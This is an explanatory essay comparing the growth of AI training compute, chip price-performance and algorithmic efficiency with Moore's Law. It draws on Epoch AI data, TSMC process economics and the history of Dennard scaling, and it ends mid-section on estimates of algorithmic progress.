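# AI progress compared with Moore's Law, and when conversational AI will be common in regulated industries

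## What does Moore's Law say, and does it still hold?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip with more of them can do more calculations at once or hold more data. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, published the first version in 1965. The industry kept close to the predicted pace for so long that people began using the name for any technology that improves at a steady exponential rate.

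People often compare progress in artificial intelligence with Moore's Law. The computing power that companies use for AI, the efficiency of AI software and its scores on many tests have all grown faster than a doubling every two years. Some observers conclude that conversational AI, software that answers people in ordinary language by text or voice, will soon be common everywhere. They include regulated industries such as medicine, finance and law, where a licence, a product approval or a supervisor governs what a firm may sell or advise. Whether this follows depends on what is growing, how long the growth can continue, and matters that better chips don't affect, such as who is liable for bad advice.

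An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, computers adjust these numbers using huge quantities of examples until the model's output is close to what its makers want. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a request. Compute means computing power or an amount of computing work. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models.

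### Moore's two forecasts

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a maker should put on one chip to get the lowest cost per component. With very few, each component carries a large share of the cost of the silicon and the package. With too many, more chips come out faulty, which raises the cost of each working chip. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components in 1965 and said it had been roughly doubling every year. He saw no reason why it should not go on doing so for ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 components in 1975.

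Moore's forecast fits ten doublings of 64, which give 65,536, better than ten doublings of the 50 he printed, which give only 51,200, so he evidently read it off a line on a graph. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, that line ran through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964. In an interview half a century later, Moore called the forecast a wild extrapolation.

The prediction came true anyway. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause to see whether it could continue. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, for a combined factor of about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learned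 to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps between components. He expected at most another factor of four from cleverness, because the newest memory chips already packed their parts almost as tightly as the line width allowed.

Without it, the increase over sixteen years is 640-fold, or a doubling about every 21 months. Moore did not publish this calculation. He wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade, and this became the commonly cited version.

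The popular 18-month figure comes from David House, an Intel executive. He reasoned that if transistor counts doubled every two years and each transistor also became faster, chip performance would double in about 18 months. His forecast was about speed, and it depended on a property of shrinking transistors that no longer holds.

### From a doubling time to a growth rate

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year, because a year holds 12/*d* doublings. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of *g* a year doubles every 12/log₂(*g*) months.

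| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | 2.5 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 11 times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 times |

Small differences in the first column become large over time. A quantity that doubles every 24 months grows 32-fold in ten years, while one that doubles every 18 months, House's figure, grows about 100-fold. AI trends are often near the bottom of the table. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs and results of AI development.

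### How smaller transistors made faster chips, until about 2005

More transistors do not by themselves make a computer faster. For about thirty years, transistor counts and speed rose together because of a second pattern, which Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, described in 1974. Moore had touched on it in 1965, when he wrote that a shrunken circuit could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

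Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage to 0.7 as well. Each transistor now takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of the old area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Its capacitance, which determines how much charge it needs to switch, also drops to 0.7. It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or roughly half. Because power and area both halve, the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre as before, even with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast.

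The weak point was the supply voltage. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, so designers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold, or the transistor switches slowly. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt that the threshold drops. Leakage was negligible while thresholds were high, but by the mid-2000s it made up a serious part of a chip's power use, and supply voltages stopped falling at around one volt.

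With the voltage fixed, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Chips were already producing almost as much heat as a fan could remove. Makers stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few billion cycles per second ever since, and used the additional transistors to put several processors on each chip. From then on, a program gained from a new chip mainly if its work could be split into many pieces that run at the same time. Modern AI models are an extreme case, since they mostly multiply large tables of numbers.

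### Four trends under one name

While Dennard scaling lasted, it was harmless to use "Moore's Law" to mean higher transistor counts, cheaper transistors, lower energy use or cheaper computing, because these all improved together, but they no longer do.

Chip makers give each generation of their manufacturing process a name such as "5-nanometre", which no longer matches any length on the chip. By TSMC's dating, the Taiwanese company, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, began volume production of its 7-nanometre process in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre in 2022 and 2-nanometre in the last quarter of 2025. The interval has grown from two years to about three, but the bigger change is that each step now adds fewer transistors. Jacobs reports in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* that the 2-nanometre process fits about 15% more transistors into the same area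 than the improved version of 3-nanometre, or up to 20% more where the circuit is pure logic. TSMC promises about 20% more again from its next full step, A14, planned for 2028. At 20% a step, doubling the number of transistors in a given area takes nearly four steps, or eight to eleven years at present intervals.

Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed much less than growth in density, because manufacturers have made chips larger. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, reports 15.3 billion transistors for its P100 chip of 2016 and 208 billion for its Blackwell chip of 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and counting only one of them gives a doubling time of 2.9 years.

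Cost per transistor, which was Moore's starting point, has done worst. TSMC does not publish what it charges for a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and press reports conflict. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, relays a price of $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, about 66% more than for a 3-nanometre one. PhoneArena, a news site about phones, later reported $22,000 to $24,000, an increase of 10% to 20%. With 15% more transistors per unit of area, the higher price would make each transistor about 44% more expensive, and the lower range would leave its cost within about 4% of the 3-nanometre level. Neither report shows the steady fall in cost that used to come with each new process.

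Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, goes further, using his consultancy's cost model to estimate that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.4 on the 5-nanometre process and about $11 on A16, a successor to 2-nanometre. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures, and outsiders cannot check the model because it is proprietary. However, TrendForce, a market research firm, cites an industry report that 2-nanometre chips need hardly any more passes through the most expensive exposure machines than 3-nanometre chips, which helps keep the cost per chip competitive. The safest reading is probably that the cost per transistor stays flat in the step to 2-nanometre and likely rises after that.

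Koomey's law, named after the American researcher Jonathan Koomey, says that the amount of computing per unit of energy doubles about every year and a half, as he found it had since the days of vacuum tubes. Dennard's scaling fits this, because each shrink of a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size cut the energy per switch to about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A new process now saves far less. Jacobs gives 25% to 30% less power at the same speed for 2-nanometre, and TSMC expects the same saving again from A14.

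Better chip design makes up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. A later Epoch AI overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to only about 29% a year. The overview's example is a Blackwell chip from 2024 that does about three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, so the slower rate seems closer to the truth, and it is well below Koomey's.

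The last measure is price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys. It matters most to anybody paying for AI, and it has not slowed. Epoch AI added up the computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers spent, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That range includes a two-year doubling.

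The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, so the trend depends heavily on one change of chip generation. The estimate also uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and it prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes their price-performance look better. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance across chip generations has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a little slower than Moore's two.

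### Why AI chips outran their transistor counts

If a transistor costs as much as it did a few years ago, a dollar can buy more computing only if each transistor does more. On AI chips, each transistor does much more. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip with the same 208 billion transistors, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, according to Epoch AI, at about 5.5 times the price after inflation. It has less than 14 times as many transistors as the P100, so each one contributes roughly 15 times as much performance.

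Specialised circuits account for a good part of this. An ordinary processor has to run any program, so much of its area goes to circuits that schedule instructions and store recently used data. An AI chip can do without most of these because its designers know that most of the work will be multiplying tables of numbers and adding up the results. They fill the space with blocks of multipliers, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A single instruction makes a block multiply two small tables, and the products go straight to the adders without being written to memory first.

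The other source is shorter numbers. Scientific computing traditionally stores a number in 32 or 64 bits (binary digits), but AI models work nearly as well with far less precise numbers. A number half as long takes half the memory to store and half the wiring to move. The circuit that multiplies two such numbers is about a quarter of the size, for the same reason that long multiplication takes a quarter of the steps when both numbers have half the digits. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Epoch weights each operation by its number of bits when comparing the P100 and the GB300, so the rise in operations per second is even larger for a model that can use short numbers.

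Epoch AI's hardware records give a sense of how much tensor cores and shorter number formats add. Without them, the number of operations per second on graphics chips, from which AI chips descend, rose only about 20% a year, doubling in just under four years. Performance per chip on AI work grew about 60% a year from 2015, doubling in about a year and a half.

Moore's 1975 argument that part of the growth came from a source with a limit applies almost exactly here. Common number formats for AI have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. More specialised circuits may still bring some gains, but a chip already dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers has less general-purpose circuitry left to remove. Another fifteenfold gain per transistor in the next ten years would be surprising.

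### Is the law over?

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's Law dead. Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, maintained the opposite. Both had a commercial interest in their position. Huang was defending the price of new graphics cards, and Intel, which runs its own factories, depends on persuading customers that its next process is worth waiting for. TSMC still releases a new process or a variant of one about every two years, and its 2-nanometre process arrived in the quarter the company had planned.

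Whether Moore's Law still holds depends on how it is defined. The number of transistors a maker can put into one package is still keeping up with the law, but only because packages keep getting larger. The density at which a factory can pack transistors is growing at a fraction of its former pace. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which is close to what Moore meant in 1965. By that definition, the law no longer holds at the leading edge. Bajarin similarly argues that engineers kept to their schedule, but the economic reason for it faded years ago.

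The two-year pace was partly the industry's own doing, since no law of physics requires it. Chip makers used Moore's Law to plan research and set targets, each assuming its rivals would be on time, and suppliers of equipment and materials followed the same schedule. When a whole industry plans around a forecast, the forecast has a good chance of coming true as long as someone can pay for the work.

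The cost of a chip factory also rises exponentially, a pattern engineers call Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock. Bajarin estimates that enough capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the 5-nanometre process and costs $28 to $30 billion for 2-nanometre and A16. Spread over five years of full production, that is about $5,300 a wafer for the older process and $9,700 for the newer ones, excluding materials and labour. One reason for the increase is that factories can reuse less equipment. They used to carry 60% to 70% of their machines over to the next process, but the newest transistors have a different shape and some of the new chips take their power through the back of the silicon.

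AI now largely pays for this. Bajarin thinks that without it the industry would have had to slow down drastically, because few other customers earn enough from a faster chip to cover the higher cost per transistor. AI companies earn enough, or expect to. They judge a chip by how much work it does per watt and per dollar. Even so, most buyers are not rushing to move to the newest process. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC (2026) earned 3% of its wafer revenue from 2-nanometre chips and 33% from the 5-nanometre process it introduced six years earlier.

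## Why has the computing power behind AI grown faster than chips have improved?

This comparison became well known largely through *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated the training compute, in total FLOP, of 15 well-known systems. Between AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, training compute rose more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

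OpenAI changed its Moore's Law figures after publication. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes the original wording, which gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's Law, with a 12-fold rise under Moore's Law. The later wording gives 3.4 months, two years and a 7-fold rise. Both rises fit a period of about five and a half years, which is 3.7 doublings at 18 months each or 2.75 at two years each. The 18-month figure is House's forecast for chip performance, so it arguably suited a comparison of computing power better than Moore's two years for transistor counts. The choice makes little difference, because training compute grew about 25,000 times as much as an 18-month doubling would give and about 43,000 times as much as a two-year doubling would.

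OpenAI counted training operations directly when a paper gave enough detail. AlexNet, for example, needed about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. For other systems, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the run, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods agree to within 10%. OpenAI claimed accuracy only within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise.

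Moore's Law describes how much fits on one chip, but a company training a model can also buy more chips and run them for longer. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Often, each chip trains a copy of the model on different examples, and the chips then combine their adjustments to the model. Beyond some number of chips, the extra examples improve each adjustment very little, but around 2016 researchers found methods that raised this limit.

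### Why the pace of 2018 did not last

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 systems going back to 1952. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010, close to Moore's Law, and about every 6 months after that. The earlier figure rests on only 19 systems, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months, but OpenAI got a similar result when it extended its own series back to 1959. Training compute would be expected to grow at about the pre-2010 pace if researchers spent roughly the same on each experiment from year to year, because better chips would then be the only source of growth.

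Sevilla and colleagues also found that compute doubled every 3.7 months across 31 systems from OpenAI's period, so the 2018 figure was about right for the years it covered. But from late 2015 a few companies began training models, including AlphaGo Zero, with 10 to 100 times as much compute as earlier trends would have predicted. Growth from the small systems of 2012 to a handful of very expensive ones in 2017 was faster than any later trend. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute for ordinary models kept doubling every 5 to 6 months, while compute for the very large ones doubled only about every 10 months. They chose the boundary between the two groups by eye, then set a statistical threshold to match, and were not confident in it.

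OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used the most compute of any model in 2020. It needed only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, according to an analysis by Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If compute had kept growing at OpenAI's rate, the largest model of 2020 would have needed about 1,500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Money explains a good part of the difference. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero. If chips became 2.8 times as cost-effective in three years, as a two-year doubling implies, a run 1,500 times as large would have cost about $19 billion. Around that time, OpenAI had $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft for all its experiments.

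Epoch AI has suggested another cause, which it calls a compute overhang. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly on existing chips. Experiments beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large clusters of connected chips dedicated to one task, which take time to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and its estimate of the slowdown depends on whether it includes two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Among models that ranked in the ten largest when they came out, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without the two programs and 3.3-fold with them, because they raise the starting point.

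### Growth since 2020, and what companies no longer publish

Language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds in training compute around 2020. Epoch AI estimates that their training compute has since grown fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The total rise among the five largest models is about 10,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a rise of about 8-fold.

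Growth of four- to fivefold a year is also consistent with the estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. At that growth rate, training would take between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25.

The trend after GPT-4 is less clear. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6 × 10^26. In September 2026 Epoch AI's summary still named xAI's next model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. By these estimates, the largest known run grew by roughly a tenth in a year and a half, when fivefold annual growth would have made it more than ten times larger. The summary may be out of date, because Epoch AI has since named a different largest data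 centre from the one it lists. If it is current, either the growth of the largest runs has paused or companies have made larger runs that outsiders cannot measure.

Companies often keep training compute secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative noted in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question for forecasters about whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. When a company doesn't publish the figure, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median across all benchmarks. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

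Epoch AI does not use this method for models that reason at length before they answer, because some of their performance comes from compute used while answering. The leading closed models of 2026, which companies sell access to but do not release, work this way, so outsiders have no reliable figure for them.

A model can also be better than its predecessor with less training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that this was very likely true of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If OpenAI had kept to that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer.

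GPT-5 was the most visible case, but not the only one. Epoch AI reports that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of five times a year would have multiplied it by 56. The largest training runs were still growing, but they did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was larger than most of its rivals and did not clearly beat them on benchmarks.

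Even the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 relies on rough estimates. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and marks the figure as imprecise. A few months later, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be only slightly below the roughly $500 million it gives for Grok 4, which used about eight times as much training compute. These estimates are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but outsiders cannot check the forecast.

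### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Training compute is a product of four factors:

training compute = price-performance × money spent on hardware × length of the run × share of the chips' capacity in use

Price-performance, in FLOP per second per dollar, times the dollars spent gives the cluster's top speed. Multiplying that by the length of the run in seconds gives the most FLOP the cluster could perform, and multiplying by the last factor, the fraction of that maximum it achieves, gives the FLOP it actually performs. Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too.

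Epoch AI gives three of the rates. Price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, as the last section described. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and the share of capacity in use about 1.1-fold. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in computing power by all three leaves growth in spending of about 2.2-fold a year (5 ÷ (1.49 × 1.4 × 1.1)).

| Factor | Growth in one year | Share of the total growth |
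|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 times | 25% |
| Money spent on hardware | 2.2 times (remainder) | 48% |
| Length of the run | 1.4 times | 21% |
| Share of capacity in use | 1.1 times | 6% |
| Training compute | 5 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms, so a factor that doubles twice counts twice as much as one that doubles once. If chips had stopped improving, the other factors would still have raised training compute about 3.4-fold a year, doubling it every 7 months. Over six years, fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by about 15,600. Better price-performance accounts for a factor of 11, and everything else for a factor of about 1,400.

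The exact split is less certain than it looks in the table. If chip price-performance doubles about every 2.5 years, as Epoch AI estimates over the longer run, the chips' share falls from 25% to 17%. The figure for capacity in use is based on only 22 models. The money figure is what remains after accounting for the other three, so any errors in them affect it too.

Epoch AI has also split the growth by counting chips instead of dollars. Since 2018 the speed of each chip has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of 3.65-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.17-fold that Epoch AI measures directly, because some models lack data for some factors. Faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth here as well, even though this method counts the full speed gain of a faster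 chip that also costs more. Transistors alone explain even less, since much of the gain in AI chips came from specialised circuits and shorter numbers.

Direct estimates of cost lead to a similar conclusion. A longer run ties up the hardware for longer, so its cost should grow with both spending on hardware and the length of the run, 2.2 × 1.4, or about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. A paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford gives 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.1, according to a summary reposted on the Longterm Wiki. That figure covers energy and the share of the hardware's useful life used by the final training run.

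*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024 and up to $10 billion by 2026. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, in 2025, is $500 million, well below that forecast.

AI's computing power has grown faster than Moore's Law mostly because budgets have grown. A company can double its spending on chips in a year if investors will fund it, but no company can double transistor density at will. Moore's Law was so useful to buyers because it made each unit of computing cheaper, which bigger budgets do not do. The growth in AI's computing power also has limits. The share of capacity in use cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, a length that frontier language models would reach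 around 2027.

### Bigger clusters and the money behind them

Pilz and colleagues (2025; summary reprinted by Human Progress) collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, covering an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity. The hardware cost and power use of the leading machines doubled each year. The growth in cost is close to the 2.2-fold remainder for spending in the table. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved only 1.25-fold a year, which is closer to Epoch AI's longer-run estimate than to its recent one.

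Training compute grows fivefold a year, while clusters grow 2.5-fold. Cluster growth, longer runs and better use of the chips together account for about 3.9-fold. The rest may come from runs that use a larger share of a cluster, or just from differences between the two datasets.

Industry owned about 40% of the computing power in this dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Few universities or governments have kept up with costs that double every year.

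The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If all of Colossus 2 worked on one training run at a third of its top speed, it could perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 in under two weeks. A real run could not be divided so evenly across a whole data centre, but if no larger run has taken place, a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the reason.

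Capital spending has also grown quickly, though more slowly than spending on the largest clusters. In April 2026, Axios's *AI's compute wars* put that year's AI capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, later counted about $725 billion in the plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, 77% more than in 2025. Axios points out that some of the money goes to leases, power contracts and maintenance. Many of the new chips will also run models rather than train them.

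The leading developers' budgets are growing faster than this total. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after $433 million in the whole of 2023. If the industry's spending is growing less than twofold a year, these companies must be taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of them at the end of 2025, so their share could still grow.

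### From initial training to reinforcement learning and use

A developer trains a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model so that it answers well. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

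Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning on a larger scale, which led to models that reason step by step before they answer. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes one, tripling post-training adds only two units, compared with 200 for tripling pre-training.

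Epoch AI's illustration for GPT-4.5 assumes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would reach about the same performance. This tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark, but it suggests why OpenAI could build a better model than GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, especially when it was short of time. Applying the new methods to a larger model would have required more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than OpenAI had.

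This shortcut works only while post-training uses little compute. By one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and each further tripling would then be as expensive as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to return to its earlier growth rate, at least for a while.

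Developers can now also improve a finished model's answers by using more computing power to run it, a step called inference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate Commerce Committee that progress from scale used to come mainly from training compute and data, and that his company had shown how to get it from inference compute too. A model that works through a problem for several minutes can do better than the same model answering at once. Its training compute is the same either way, so training compute alone is no longer enough to predict how well the model will perform.

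The usual estimates of training compute count only the final run, so they don't capture everything a company spends on developing a model. Epoch AI's analysis of press reports indicates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or to running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run for its flagship model probably shrank over the same period. Developers can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and there is no agreed rule for whether to count the large model's compute in the smaller one's total.

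FLOP counts are also a poor measure of the capacity to run models. To write each new word, a chip must read the model's numbers from memory, so the speed of the memory and of the links between chips often matters more than the speed of the arithmetic. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

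## How much do better algorithms add, and how fast is AI getting cheaper?

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, so developers must also have learned to get more out of each FLOP. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The term covers improvements in model design, training methods and usually the choice of training text, because most estimates cannot separate better text from better use of the same text.

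Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If the compute needed falls from 100 units to 25 in two years, efficiency has risen fourfold, or doubled every year. Accuracy is harder to compare directly because equal gains can reflect very different reductions in error. A five-point gain from 89% to 94% cuts errors by a little less than half, while one from 94.99% to 99.99% cuts them 500-fold.

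### From image recognition to language

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020), gave the first well-known estimate for modern AI. Their baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 model whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained later designs from scratch and counted the FLOP each one used to match that accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Doubling every two years would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

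EfficientNet matched AlexNet with 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much computation. An earlier design, GoogLeNet, used more than twice as much computation per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes, so its training took about a quarter of the computation overall.

The measured gain depends on the target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises the more general problem that an old design can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. For a hard target, the old design might need an almost unlimited amount, and algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same doubling time, 17 months,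 for a harder image target, but a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation, so the pace for images did not predict the pace for language.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared how well each model predicted the next piece of text in standard collections of English, and began with a known pattern:

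prediction error = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the error. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by fixed factors for each calendar year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they really were. The factors that best fit the data measure one year of progress. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the product of the two factors gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance. They found that this compute halved about every 8 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a nearly threefold gain a year.

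Threefold a year became the standard figure, but the method behind it assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also had the best algorithms, the calculation can confuse the effect of compute with the effect of algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the 2024 paper describes this objection, raised by the researcher Parker Whitfill, as potentially devastating. Whitfill argues that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. The 2024 estimate also leaves out post-training, which has since become a major source of improvement.

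### Why recent estimates are higher

Newer studies measure performance by benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability additional compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from the only three model families found in which the models differed in size but shared the same recipe. All three were from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Compute alone would have to grow about sixfold a year to produce the same rise, because its natural logarithm would have to increase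 by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77.

Their central estimate is therefore a 6-fold gain a year, but the plausible range is 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from Meta's Llama 2 models gives a gain of about 4-fold a year, while using its Llama 3.1 models gives about 20-fold. Extra compute improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 models, so the calculation attributes more of the overall improvement to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The newsletter quoted above gives a best guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

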